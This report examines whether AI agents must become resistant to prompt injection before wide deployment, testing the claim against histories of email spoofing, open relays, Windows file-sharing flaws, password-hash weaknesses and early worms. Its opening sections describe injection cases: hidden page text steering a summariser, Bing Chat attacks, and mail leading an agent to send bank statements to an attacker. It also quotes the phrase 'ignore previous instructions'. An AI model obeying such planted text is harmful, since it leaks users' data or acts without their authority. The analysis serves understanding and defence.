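# Technologies That Spread Despite Known Insecurity, from Email to Consumer Devices, and What They Suggest About AI Agents

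## The claim that AI agents must wait for security, and how history can test it

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions with tools on a person's behalf, such as reading mail, browsing the web, running code or paying a bill. A language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Agents inherit a weakness from these models called prompt injection. Someone plants text in a web page, an email or a file, and the system follows it as if it were an instruction from the user instead of treating it as data. No complete fix exists. Some developers and commentators therefore predict that people will not deploy AI agents widely until the agents resist prompt injection. This report calls that prediction the waiting claim.

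Earlier technologies can help test the reasoning behind the claim that AI agents must wait for security. Email, the networking in early versions of Windows, the Flash browser plug-in for animation and video, and internet-connected home devices such as cameras all reached mass use with a known insecurity, meaning a weakness that competent people had already described in public. Most of the protections were retrofits, which engineers added after the technology was in wide use, and often only after large losses.

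### Prompt injection

Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page about sourdough. Near the bottom, in white text on a white background, the page's owner has asked any AI that summarises the page to finish with a couplet about ducks. The user cannot see this line, but the assistant receives it with the rest of the page and ends its summary with the couplet. Nobody is hurt, but a stranger has steered the user's assistant without touching the user's computer or account.

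Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, tried much the same thing on a real product. The Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could read and summarise whatever page the user had open, and instructions on that page affected the assistant even when the user could not see them. Earlier work had mostly dealt with users who attack a chatbot through their own messages. This paper introduced indirect attacks, in which the attacker writes something and waits for a system to retrieve it.

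A person would rarely fall for prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger, then tells the clerk to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The clerk knows which requests a customer may make, but a language model has no such fixed rule. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A developer joins the application's own instructions and the outside text into one prompt, and the model predicts the next fragment of text from all of it, without separating commands from content.

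The title of David C's article refers to SQL injection, an older attack. Websites query their databases in a language called SQL, and an attacker can type SQL into a form field to make the database run it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text to the database in such a way that the database can never interpret it as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. Developers can train a model to prioritise trusted instructions, mark off outside text, or scan for suspicious phrases, but these measures only make a successful attack less likely. David C sees a good chance that prompt injection will never be mitigated as fully as SQL injection can be. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI has also conceded the problem may never be fully solved.

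The damage a prompt injection can do grows with the system's permissions, meaning the data and actions it can reach. An assistant that only summarises can give a false summary or recommend a bad link, which is a real but limited harm. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a more serious case, in which a user asks an agent to deal with the night's email and text in one message leads it to look for bank statements and send them to the attacker. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), the risk changes when the model gets credentials or an action interface, because an injection can then disclose data or make changes that nobody authorised. David C's rule of thumb is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

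### Two forms of the waiting claim

In 2024, when many people were asking why agents were taking so long to become effective and common, a forum user writing as eggsyntax suggested that this was plausibly because nobody had managed to make them robust against prompt injection. Eggsyntax described this as thinking out loud and immediately offered counterevidence. Based on experience with startups and the record of companies that put household devices online with hardly any security, eggsyntax expected at least a couple of firms to be selling useful agents anyway and glossing over the security problem, but knew of none.

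If sellers routinely ship insecure products, the absence of insecure agents in 2024 suggests that something other than security was holding agents back. People who replied suggested that developers had not trained the models for long sequences of decisions, and that a system that is right nine times in ten is not good enough for many jobs. Eggsyntax agreed that reliability was part of the problem. Later events also suggest that security was not the obstacle. By early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that works through the user's messaging apps, was two months old and had over 114,000 stars (endorsements from users of the code-sharing site GitHub), according to the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2026). Willison had long warned about prompt injection and did not think that anyone had solved it.

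The claim that agents must wait for security has a strong form and a weak form, and people often confuse them. In the strong form, agents will not be widely deployed until they can resist attacks. In the weak form, agents may spread widely before then, but their poor resistance limits which permissions people give them and where people use them. A company that lets an agent draft replies but not send them fits the weak form. It isn't evidence for the strong form, because the company is already using the agent.

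Willison once came close to the strong form of this claim. Willison (2024), in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, called agents perpetually "coming soon" and blamed their gullibility, which he thought also led to prompt injection. He was beginning to think that the popular idea of an agent depended on AGI, meaning AI with human-level general abilities. A year later Willison (2025), in *2025*, judged himself half right. The assistant that does anything one asks had not arrived, but agents for coding and search had, and he found them extraordinarily useful. His view changed partly because he had settled on a modest definition of an agent, as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

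His earlier argument also mixes doubts about usefulness with doubts about security, which should be kept separate. He asked how good a digital assistant could be if it cannot tell truth from fiction. That question is about usefulness, because an assistant that believes everything it reads might fail at its job even without attackers, whereas the claim that agents must wait for security is about attackers. Histories of insecure products are evidence of whether people will use something that works but is dangerous, and are of little help in predicting whether they will use something that doesn't work.

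Other statements are harder to classify. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, describes security as "a primary barrier" to deploying agents, which could mean that it prevents deployment or only makes it harder. David C offers the weak form as advice, saying that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. The Decoder (2025), citing another outlet, reported that OpenAI had delayed its Operator agent over prompt injection. That delay fits both forms, since a company can postpone a product without waiting for a solution.

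The word "resist" also makes the strong form ambiguous. If it means immunity, and immunity never comes, the strong form implies that people will never deploy agents widely, which few would accept. If it means "enough resistance", someone has to say in advance how much is enough. Otherwise a defender of the claim can count any agent that becomes popular as resistant enough, and no evidence could contradict the claim. A fair reading, and the one that history can test, is that agents will not reach mass use while security specialists still say publicly that the problem is unsolved and serious.

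### Why it matters which form is right

If the strong form is true, prompt injection is the bottleneck, and progress on resisting it brings wide deployment forward. Someone who wants AI to arrive more slowly would have to count that as a drawback of the research. If the strong form is false, agents spread either way, and the same research mainly reduces the harm they do as they spread. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) acknowledges funding from Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving, two philanthropic organisations. For a funder whose aim is safety, such a grant achieves something quite different depending on whether the strong form is true.

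If the weak form is right, the answer is mixed, because better resistance would loosen permissions more than it would add users. Something like this may have happened in August 2026, when Anthropic changed the default in most plans of its coding agent, Claude Code, so that a second model, instead of the user, decides whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic cited a test it had commissioned in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and within weeks he reported an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger claims works 80% of the time, though it relies on a malicious download rather than an injected instruction. Anthropic also cited its own trial, in which human reviewers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, while the automatic check would have blocked 89%. It may therefore have loosened the setting as much because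 human review was weak as because resistance had improved.

### What a counterexample can and cannot do

The strong form of the claim depends on the general premise that a technology with a serious, publicly known security weakness does not reach wide use until someone repairs the weakness. A single technology that spread widely before its weakness was repaired is enough to refute this premise, even if ten others failed.

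Even if history refutes the general premise that technologies must be secure before they spread, the forecast about AI agents could still be right. Someone could argue that agents are special, perhaps because a single agent can have access to a person's mail, files and payments, or because no fix is in sight as there was for SQL injection. The histories of email and Flash cannot settle that argument. But without the general premise, anyone who defends the strong form of the claim needs a reason that applies to agents in particular.

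We also cannot use such cases to estimate how often insecurity stops a technology. Email, Windows networking, Flash and connected home devices are on the list because they reached mass use. Cases picked this way would all be successes whether 90% of insecure technologies reach mass use or only 5% do, so they rule out only the possibility that none do. Adding more successes would not help unless we also knew how many insecure technologies had failed. To estimate the share that succeed, a researcher would need a list of technologies chosen because they were insecure at the outset, whether or not they later reached mass use. Such a list would be hard to compile because products that fail early leave few records.

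Comparing technologies that spread despite insecurity with those that insecurity stopped can show how their circumstances differed, such as who bore the losses or who had the power to refuse the product. The comparison can't show how often insecurity stops a technology, because both groups of examples were chosen for their outcomes.

### Terms and questions for the histories

A *server* is a computer, or a program running on one, that answers requests from other machines. A mail server, for instance, accepts and delivers messages. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) defines a *protocol* as a standardised set of rules for the format and exchange of data between systems. A *port* is a numbered entrance to a machine, where a particular program accepts connections from the network. If a port is open to the whole internet, any stranger can send requests to the program behind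 it. A *patch* is a correction that a program's maker issues after release, and it protects only the machines on which somebody installs it.

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without human help. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one that disabled more than 6,000 computers, by some estimates a tenth of the internet at the time. A *botnet* is a set of compromised machines controlled by one party, typically to send spam or flood a website with traffic. Their owners often don't notice, and the damage falls on other people.

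Each of the histories ends with answers to the same four questions:

1. Who knew of the weakness, and when?
2. How many people used the technology then?
3. What was the first large harm?
4. Who changed the default, and how many years later?

The date of the first warning and the number of users at that date determine whether a case counts. If experts learned of the flaw only after everyone had the product, it did not spread despite known insecurity. The fourth question is about the default, the setting a product has when the user changes nothing, because most people go without a protection that they have to find and switch on. The count of years starts at the first public warning, though years may prove to be the wrong unit for agents. Bucknall and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which agents connect to outside tools, had over 70,000 potential servers about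 15 months after its launch, while the internet took some two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts.

Web encryption is a good test case. HTTP, the protocol of the World Wide Web, became a published standard in 1996 without native encryption, so anyone positioned between a reader and a website could read or alter the traffic. Engineers knew this, and the browser company Netscape was building a cryptographic layer at about the same time. HTTPS, the encrypted version, became a standard in 2000. Yet Bucknall and colleagues report that half of the most popular websites still used plain HTTP by default in 2017. Site owners had to buy a certificate, and the setup was notoriously difficult. Three changes made encryption widespread: the Let's Encrypt service made certificates cheaper and simpler to get, browsers began to warn users about insecure sites, and the US government required HTTPS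 on federal websites by the end of 2016.

The answer to the fourth question is roughly two decades. Much of the push came from browser makers and a certificate provider, and little came from site owners. The question of when the unencrypted web first did serious harm is hard to answer, because eavesdroppers leave few traces.

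## 1971 to 1996: email spread on a protocol that could not check the sender

Email began before the internet, on the large shared computers of the 1960s, some of which let users leave messages for each other (Partridge, 2008). From 1971 mail also travelled between machines on the ARPANET, the US Defense Department research network that grew into the internet. The network's engineers published their proposals and standards in a numbered series called Requests for Comments, or RFCs. In August 1982 RFC 821 set out the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), the rules by which one mail server hands a message to another. Servers still use an extended version of it. SMTP did nothing to prevent forged mail, though engineers had been writing about the problem for nine years when RFC 821 was published.

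### How SMTP delivers a forged letter

Under the rules that Postel (1982), in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, laid down, the sending machine names the sender, then the recipient, and then transmits the message. The commands are ordinary text, so a person can type them by hand. Suppose a stranger wants Ana, who has a mailbox at a college, to receive a letter that seems to come from the manager of her bank. The stranger connects to the college's mail server and sends these lines:

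| Line | Purpose | What RFC 821 has the server check, apart from syntax |
|---|---|---|
| `HELO bank.example` | Gives the name of the sending machine | Nothing |
| `MAIL FROM:<manager@bank.example>` | Gives a return address for reports of failed delivery | Nothing |
| `RCPT TO:<ana@college.example>` | Names the recipient | Whether it can accept mail for that address |
| `DATA` | Announces the message | Whether the earlier steps are complete |
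| `From: Manager <manager@bank.example>` | Tells Ana who wrote the letter | Nothing, because this line is already part of the message |
| `Please confirm your account number.` | The letter itself | Nothing |
| `.` | A full stop alone on a line ends the message | Whether it can process the message |

The server answers each command with a number, usually 250 for "OK". In Postel's example, Smith writes to three people at another machine. The server rejects one of them, Green, with code 550 because Green has no mailbox there. It accepts Smith as the sender, and nothing in the exchange verifies that he sent the message.

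In the opening exchange, which includes the HELO line, each machine only states its own name, though Postel presents the exchange as a way for hosts to be sure whom they have reached. The receiving server stamps the message with the time and the identity of the machine that delivered it, so a forgery can leave a trace for anyone who knows how to read the stamps, but Ana would probably look only at the From line.

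The message carries two sender addresses, much as a paper letter has a return address on the envelope and a letterhead inside. The server uses the MAIL FROM address, which Ana may never notice. Ana reads the From line, which the server passes along as text. The two addresses can differ for good reasons. Postel mentions, for instance, senders who want error reports to go to a special mailbox. Requiring the addresses to match would have blocked legitimate mail, and it would not have stopped the stranger, who typed the bank's address in both places. Engineers call sending a message under a false sender's name or address *spoofing*.

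### Why servers carried mail for strangers

RFC 821 also let a server relay mail that was neither from nor for its own users. Postel called relaying an important feature, since many machines in 1982 could not reach each other directly. A sender could even specify which machines a message would pass through on the way. Living Internet's *Email History* describes a system that Dave Crocker began building at the University of Delaware in 1978 to relay mail over telephone lines for US Army sites with no direct ARPANET connection. Later, many personal computers were online only now and then, and they handed their outgoing mail to a relay that could keep trying until it got through.

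A server that relays mail for anybody is an *open relay*. The standard let a server refuse to relay mail, but gave it no way to verify who was making the request. Running an open relay caused little trouble while the network was small and its users mostly knew each other.

Bulk mailers later exploited open relays by sending them one copy of an advertisement with a long list of recipients, which left the relay's owner to pay for the deliveries. The relay also helped to disguise where the mail had started. Klensin (2008), in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, the revised standard that replaced Postel's, notes that people had used relays in "hostile efforts" to hide the origins of mail, and that some sites had restricted relaying to sources they knew.

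### What engineers knew before 1982

The earliest warning appears in *A Mail Box Protocol, Version-2* (Watson, 1971), which proposed a way for one site to send documents to another, where a printer would print them by default. Somebody had objected that anyone could fill a site's printer with garbage, by accident or on purpose. Watson reported that discussions had produced no simple and satisfactory solution. While engineers were still designing network mail, he recommended starting without standard safeguards, which he wrote they could easily add later "if they really prove necessary".

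Two years later, White (1973) addressed forgery in *A Proposed Mail Protocol*, which listed verifying an author's identity among the features of a complete mail system. A receiving server could ask the author for a password before accepting the mail, and White expected one or two sites on the network to offer password checking as a service. The plan also covered permanent archives, delivery receipts and much else. Word to the Wise's *Email History through RFCs* calls it very complex and useful mainly for showing how simple SMTP is by comparison. Engineers did not build White's system, and people kept sending mail through an extra command in the file transfer protocol.

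In September of the same year, *Standardizing Network Mail Headers* (1973) proposed, as an interim measure, that each message begin with From, Date and Subject lines written into the text. Email still works this way, which is why the stranger in the example can type any name into the From line.

In *On the Problem of Signature Authentication for Network Mail* (1974), Bob Thomas of BBN, the company that had built much of the ARPANET, asked how a recipient could be certain that the name in the From field was authentic. He rejected passwords as impractical. A sending program would have to store its password somewhere, and others might find it. If a password leaked, both ends would have to change it together. Secure mail would probably also need a password for each pair of hosts, which he counted as N × N passwords for a network of N hosts.

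He proposed using the connection as proof of identity. Every ARPANET connection ran between two numbered endpoints called sockets, much like the ports of today's internet, and a receiving machine could tell which socket the other side was using. Each host would reserve a socket, number 232 in the planned trial, and let only its mail program use it. Mail from that socket would be marked as authentic. A server could refuse other mail, or accept it and mark it as unauthenticated.

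The mark would have meant only that the sending host vouched for its user, as Thomas said, and he expected readers to judge how careful each host was. People could do that on a network of a few dozen sites, but not on one with millions of machines. The scheme also assumed that the person writing the mail did not control the machine. That was generally true of a shared computer with an administrator, but the owner of a personal computer can send from any socket. Even if the whole network had adopted the proposal in 1974, the scheme would probably have failed by the 1990s.

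Thomas announced an experiment, but no general system followed. *Email Bibliographic Timeline* (2022) dates the first attempt to authenticate the senders of internet mail to June 2004, thirty years after his note. William Leibzon came across the note in 2005 and remarked on the spf-discuss mailing list, in a post titled *Back to the future (email path authentication in 1975)*, that the internet had taken "only about 30 years" to start practical work on sender authentication.

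People were also thinking about unwanted mail. Crocker (1973), in *Mail Priority*, suggested an urgency scale from ten, for a message worth a phone call in the middle of the night, down to zero, for junk mail. Postel (1975), in *On the Junk Mail Problem*, dealt with unwanted messages of any kind, and worried that a faulty machine might flood another with them. Each ARPANET host connected to the network through a small dedicated computer called an IMP. A host could not tell its IMP to block traffic from a particular source, so it had to read everything it was sent to get the messages it wanted. Postel proposed letting a host tell its IMP to refuse messages from a given host, which it could do automatically once unwanted traffic passed some threshold. This is an early description of a blocklist, although it would have blocked whole machines and everyone who used them.

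Seven years later, Postel wrote RFC 821, which defined SMTP and gave its objective as transferring mail "reliably and efficiently". Its table of contents has no entry for security, and its mail procedure includes no version of Thomas's mark. *SMTP History* (Partridge, 2022) describes SMTP as Postel's rethinking, after feedback, of an earlier protocol he had written with Suzanne Sluizer.

In Crocker's (1982) *Standard for the Format of ARPA Internet Text Messages*, the companion standard for message format, the Sender field contains the "authenticated identity" of whoever sends the message. This makes sense if mail comes from a shared computer that has already required its users to log in. The protocol left the checking to the hosts, but the small personal machines that later began to send mail did not check senders. According to Klensin, some could not keep track of the time, others could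 not identify their own names, and none could meet the old assumption about authenticated addresses.

In his section on security, written long after email had reached mass use, Klensin calls SMTP mail "inherently insecure." He says that even fairly casual users can forge a message that will fool a naive recipient, and that fooling an expert is somewhat harder but not hard enough to deter a determined forger. He still considers it largely misguided to stop people from putting someone else's address in the From line, because that would get in the way of an assistant who writes on a manager's behalf. He advises against disabling useful functions for a small margin of protection. Some of the openness was therefore deliberate, and Klensin was still defending it in 2008.

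### Why Privacy Enhanced Mail did not replace ordinary mail

A secure alternative existed well before most people had email. *Privacy Enhancement for Internet Electronic Mail* (Linn, 1987) presented the first design for what became Privacy Enhanced Mail (PEM). The sender's program computes a short code from the message and a secret key. Nobody without the key can produce a matching code for a forged or altered message, so the recipient can confirm who sent the message and that nobody has changed it. The sender can also encrypt the text. All of this happens on the two users' machines and the mail servers in between need no changes, so one site, or even one user, could start using it without waiting for the rest of the internet.

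Hardly anyone did, and the design suggests why. The sender and recipient had to hold suitable keys before they could exchange protected mail. In the simplest arrangement, each pair of correspondents shares a secret key, which raises the same objection Thomas made to passwords. A thousand people who all write to each other need 499,500 keys. Public-key cryptography removes most of these, because each person can publish one key and keep a matching one secret. But then Ana needs assurance that the key with the bank manager's name on it belongs to the manager. Later versions of PEM relied on certificates, signed statements by an authority that a key belongs to a certain person or organisation. Someone had to set up those authorities, and users had to apply to them. Linn's document left key management to a later RFC and allowed people to distribute keys by hand in the meantime.

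PEM was also of little use to the first people who adopted it. Linn notes that a sender must know whether the recipient has the software, because a recipient without it may be unable to read the message. If one user in ten has PEM and people write to each other at random, only one message in a hundred is between two people who have it. Encryption is still useful at that stage, because two colleagues who both want secrecy can have it immediately. Protection against forgery takes longer to become useful. As long as most honest mail is unsigned, Ana has no reason to suspect an unsigned message from her bank. Signatures start to protect her once the bank signs everything and she knows that it does.

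Making signatures compulsory would have avoided this problem, but it would also have cut off everyone who had not upgraded. Email's designers avoided such changes. *A history of e-mail* praises adding features selectively and incrementally, so that the existing system keeps working for its users. Klensin likewise requires any extension of SMTP to let older software go on working acceptably, and observes that protocols with few options tend to become ubiquitous, while those with many tend to become obscure. The obstacles to PEM all applied at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to its failure. In 2008 Klensin still described two other systems of the same type, PGP and S/MIME, as where "real mail security" lay, but most people's mail used neither.

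### The first abuses, 1978 to 1996

By 1974 the ARPANET had hundreds of military email users, according to nethistory.info's *Internet history*, and within a few years mail made up three quarters of its traffic. In May 1978 the network got its first known mass advertisement, from Gary Thuerk, a marketer at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) who wanted people on the west coast to see the company's new computers. Templeton's *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978*, which draws on Thuerk's recollections, says DEC staff typed in the Californian addresses by hand from a printed directory of ARPANET users. The mail program took only 320 addresses and the rest spilled into the body of the message, so the staff sent it again to the people it had missed. CJR's *And that's the way it was* (2013) puts the total at 393 recipients. The Mary Sue's *Today in History*, a light piece and a weak source for numbers,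 says the network had 2,600 users. If both are right, the advertisement reached about 15% of the network's users.

The Defense Communications Agency, which ran the ARPANET, immediately complained to Thuerk's boss and told users that the mailing was a flagrant violation because the network was for official government business only. One user in Utah said the message had shut down his system. Thuerk says that only three copies went there and that the disks must already have been nearly full. Templeton thinks the hostile response probably kept the problem from coming back for many years. If he is right, the people who ran the network protected it because they knew the sender and could complain to his employer. Nobody changed the mail software to prevent another such mailing.

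That kind of protection weakened as commercial providers opened the internet to anyone who paid. In April 1994 Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, two immigration lawyers in Arizona, advertised their help with the US green card lottery in more than 5,000 discussion groups on Usenet. Usenet is a system of public message boards that does not rely on SMTP, but it was open to abuse in the same way. *Reflections on the 25th Anniversary of Spam* (Templeton, 2003) dates the use of "spam" for a mass Usenet posting to 1993. Thousands of people sent the lawyers angry replies, which overloaded their internet provider, and it closed their account. Canter and Siegel claimed to have made about $100,000 from the advertisement, and they wrote a book telling others how to do it. In 1978 a complaint to the sender's employer had been enough, but Canter and Siegel worked for themselves and could find another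 provider.

The first *phishing* happened on America Online (AOL), a paid service with its own mail and instant messages. Phishing means tricking a person into giving up credentials or money through a message that poses as a trusted party. The attackers posed as AOL staff and asked members to confirm their passwords or card numbers. Koceilah Rekouche, who wrote a program called AOHell that automated the trick, later dated this feature to January 1995. The word "phishing" appeared in a Usenet group about AOL a year after that. Attentive members could see which account had sent the request, but the attackers did not have to forge the account name because an official-sounding one was enough.

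### Three answers for email

The engineers who designed network mail knew of its weaknesses and wrote about them publicly before SMTP existed. Watson described flooding in 1971, White described forgery in 1973, and Thomas proposed a specific defence against forgery in 1974.

Very few people used email then. The counts below from 1982 onward come from surveys by the network engineer Mark Lottor and measure host computers, not people. One host in 1982 might have served hundreds of users, but by 1996 many served only one, so the number of users grew more slowly than the number of hosts.

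| Date | Event | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Thomas's proposal | Hundreds of military email users (nethistory.info) |
| 1978 | DEC mailing | 2,600 people on the ARPANET (The Mary Sue) |
| 1982 | SMTP standard | Just over 200 hosts |
| End of 1987 | Year of the first PEM design | 28,000 hosts |
| Early 1994 | Canter and Siegel's posting | Over 2 million hosts |
| January 1996 | "Phishing" in print | Over 9 million hosts, and about 5 million AOL members |

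The first commercial webmail service opened in September 1995, according to the *Email Bibliographic Timeline*. The first warnings were therefore published about twenty years before mass use, so email counts as a case of known insecurity.

The first large harm from forged email has no clear date. The DEC mailing annoyed a few hundred people and went out under Thuerk's own name. Canter and Siegel signed their posting. The phishers on AOL did not use SMTP. The worm of 1988 entered some machines through Sendmail, a popular mail server program, but it used a debugging feature that had been left on. Checking the sender's identity would not have stopped it. Some bulk mailers were disguising their addresses by the mid-1990s, but the large losses from forged mail came after 1996. For some twenty years, then, people who ignored Thomas's warning and used email were unlikely to lose much by it.

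## 1992 to 2026: Windows went online with its services open, and worms forced a change

Forged email did little serious damage for two decades after engineers first warned about it, but Windows users were harmed sooner. In October 1992 Microsoft released Windows for Workgroups, which let personal computers in one office share files and printers. Within five years, strangers could reach the same kind of service over the internet. Between 1999 and 2003 a series of viruses and worms spread among Windows machines, and in August 2004 Microsoft changed Windows' default settings.

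### File sharing for people in one building

The design is older than Windows for Workgroups. In 1984 IBM wrote NetBIOS, a set of functions that let programs on a small network find each other and exchange data. Soon afterwards, according to *CIFS Explained*, Microsoft and Intel created the first version of what became Server Message Block (SMB), the protocol for opening files or using a printer on another machine, and chose NetBIOS to carry it. Anyone who could reach a machine on a small office network probably worked nearby.

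Engineers later found ways to carry NetBIOS over TCP/IP, the protocols of the internet. This suited companies with several offices, but a machine that shared files with colleagues now also shared them with anyone who could connect to its port 139. Many home users exposed their files in the same way without knowing it. Windows 95 shared no folders by default, but a person who turned sharing on between two computers at home would normally share the same folders over the modem.

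In January 1997 a security researcher who used the name Hobbit described what an outsider could do with these open services. The outsider tries port 139 at one address after another, and a machine that accepts the connection probably runs SMB. A query with a wildcard in place of the machine's name usually returns its real name, and often the name of whoever is logged in, which helps with guessing passwords. To open a session, the caller must give the machine's name correctly but may give any name for itself. *CIFS* (Hobbit, 1997) found that Microsoft's servers ignored the internet address a connection came from. Once the session is open, the caller can ask for a list of shared folders and printers.

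Hobbit also complained that Windows systems came with poor security settings, which new owners seldom changed or even looked at before connecting the machines to the internet. He admitted that many of the ideas in the paper were not new. *New CIFS paper up for grabs* (Hobbit, 1997), posted in February to Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, recommended the paper to anyone running Windows 95 or its business counterpart, Windows NT. Microsoft, meanwhile, was trying to get the protocol used more widely. In December Leach and Naik (1997) published a draft that proposed it as a "Common Internet File System".

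### Windows 95 and the programs it ran

An operating system can limit what each program may do, so that a game, for example, cannot read payroll files. Windows NT had file permissions and a separate administrator account. Windows 95 had neither, so any program could read, change or delete any file on the disk. Anyone could also bypass the password prompt at startup and reach the desktop by pressing Escape.

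In August 1998 a group of hackers called the Cult of the Dead Cow demonstrated the consequences with a program named Back Orifice. Once it was running on a Windows 95 or 98 machine, someone elsewhere could record what the owner typed, capture the screen, copy files and list the passwords that Windows had saved. It did not appear in the list of running programs that Windows showed when the owner pressed Ctrl+Alt+Delete. Cult of the Dead Cow (1998) explained that the program did not rely on bugs, because it used only functions that Microsoft had documented for programmers. The group claimed 35,000 downloads within about four days, but it had an interest in the figure, which must include many curious people who attacked nobody.

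Microsoft (1998) replied in a bulletin that Back Orifice exposed no security issue in Windows, because the victim had to install the program or be tricked into installing it, and the attacker had to know the machine's internet address and connect to it directly. The hackers answered that their program could search ranges of addresses for machines running it, and that other flaws let an attacker start a program without the owner's help. They agreed with Microsoft on how Windows 95 worked but not on whether that was a weakness. The bulletin conceded that neither Windows 95 nor Windows 98 was "designed to be resistant to all forms and intensities of attacks", and suggested Windows NT to people who needed more protection. A year later, when a new version of Back Orifice was due, Microsoft said the original had threatened users of Windows 95 and Windows 98.

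### How the LAN Manager hash shrank the search for a password

Windows NT had weaknesses of its own, partly because it had to work with older machines. A well-designed system stores a *hash* of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but practically impossible to reverse. Someone who steals the hash has to guess passwords, hash each guess and compare the results, so the protection depends on how many guesses it takes.

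Schneier and Mudge (1998), in *Cryptanalysis of Microsoft's Point-to-Point Tunneling Protocol (PPTP)*, describe the LAN Manager hash, which Microsoft had developed for IBM's OS/2 system and then brought into Windows. Suppose the password is `PurpleElephant`. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Cut the password to 14 characters, or fill it up to 14 if it is shorter. This one has exactly 14.
2. Change all letters to capitals, which gives `PURPLEELEPHANT`.
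3. Split it into two halves of seven characters, `PURPLEE` and `LEPHANT`.
4. Use each half as a key to encrypt the same fixed value.
5. Join the two results to make the hash.

An attacker can guess each half separately. A US keyboard can type 95 different characters, or 69 if small letters count as capitals, so the numbers for a password of 14 characters are these:

| What the attacker must search | Number of possibilities |
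|---|---|
| All 14 characters, capitals and small letters distinct | 95¹⁴, about 4.9 × 10²⁷ |
| All 14 characters, capitals only | 69¹⁴, about 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| One half of seven characters, capitals only | 69⁷, about 7.4 × 10¹² |

An attacker needs to run through the possibilities in the last line only once to find both halves of the password, because they can compare each result with both halves of the hash. The design reduces the work by a factor of about 650 trillion, and nearly all of that reduction comes from splitting the password. A longer password barely helps, because the attacker still searches only seven characters at a time.

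Mudge belonged to the L0pht, a Boston hacker group that published a program called L0phtCrack to do the guessing. An ordinary fast PC of 1998 could try every combination of the 26 letters in 26 hours, and every combination of letters and digits in about 250. There are about eight billion strings of seven letters, so the PC was testing some 86,000 a second. At that speed, trying every combination of all 69 characters would take one PC 2.7 years, or a hundred PCs ten days. If Windows had hashed a 14-character password as a whole and distinguished capitals from lowercase, the same PC would have needed more than four trillion years to try every combination of letters and digits.

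Microsoft had given Windows NT a better hash, which kept lowercase letters and treated the password as one piece. But whenever someone logged in, Windows sent encrypted replies computed from both the old and new hashes over the network. *SMB signing NT chall / response* (Mudge, 1998) showed that the encryption was little obstacle, because Windows built each reply in three independent pieces, and the last piece depended on only two unknown bytes, or 65,536 possibilities. An attacker who could listen to a login could begin guessing, first finding the all-capitals version of the password through the old hash and then testing which letters were lowercase. For a 14-letter password, that second step takes at most 16,384 attempts.

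The L0pht released the first version of L0phtCrack, its password cracker, in 1997, when an attacker still needed an administrator's rights to read the stored password hashes. Mike Nash, who ran marketing for Windows NT Server, said companies should protect the administrator's password and insist on passwords that are hard to guess (Lange, 1997, *Hackers keep the heat on Windows NT security*). That advice would have stopped an attacker who tried dictionary words, but not one who tried every combination. Mudge, a member of the L0pht, replied that even `s753@6yz` was no longer safe.

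Microsoft produced a fix that stopped Windows from sending the old hash, but it worked only on networks where every machine ran Windows NT. Mudge thought few companies had such a network, because nearly all still used Windows 95 or Windows for Workgroups somewhere. As long as one old machine had to log in, everyone's password was only as safe as the old hash. Microsoft also withdrew a first version of the fix after testing showed it broke many functions of NT.

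All of this came too late to affect the first wave of Windows 95 sales. By the usual press counts, Microsoft sold about seven million copies in the first five weeks after the August 1995 launch and about 40 million in the first year. Hobbit's paper and L0phtCrack both came after that. The weaknesses were public knowledge by the time Windows 98 and Windows XP went on sale, but the warnings had no visible effect on their sales.

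### Melissa and ILOVEYOU, 1999 and 2000

Unlike a worm, a virus needs a person's help to spread, such as opening a file. The first viruses to halt large companies' mail systems used macros and scripts, small programs that a document or message can carry. Microsoft Word could run macros so that offices could automate paperwork. The danger was already known, because a virus called Concept had spread through Word macros in 1995.

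Melissa appeared on 26 March 1999 as a Word document attached to an email. When somebody opened it and let its macro run, the macro made Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, send copies to the first 50 addresses in that person's address book. Word 97 displayed a warning first, but the document seemed to come from a colleague, and many people clicked through. Several large companies shut down their mail servers because of the volume of mail. The man who wrote Melissa accepted in his plea agreement that it had caused more than $80 million in damage.

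ILOVEYOU followed on 4 May 2000. Its attachment was a script with a name ending in `.TXT.vbs`, but Windows hid the `.vbs` by default, so it looked like a harmless text file. The script sent itself to everyone in the user's address book and overwrote pictures and other files. Press estimates ran to tens of millions of machines, but these were not measurements like those researchers made of later worms.

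Melissa and ILOVEYOU did not rely on bugs that Microsoft could patch. Word ran macros and Outlook sent mail at a program's request because Microsoft had designed them to. Cult of the Dead Cow had said the same about the Windows functions used by its program Back Orifice. Fixing the problem meant removing a function that some customers used. A month after ILOVEYOU, Microsoft offered an Outlook update that blocked attachments containing programs, but people had to find and install it themselves.

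### Code Red, July 2001

The Code Red worm spread without anyone having to open anything, through a flaw in Internet Information Services, Microsoft's web server program. The security company eEye made the flaw public on 18 June 2001, and *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) dates Microsoft's patch to 26 June. The three researchers worked at CAIDA, a San Diego research centre that measures internet traffic, and monitored a large block of unused addresses. Legitimate traffic had no reason to go there, so a machine that repeatedly tried to connect was almost certainly infected.

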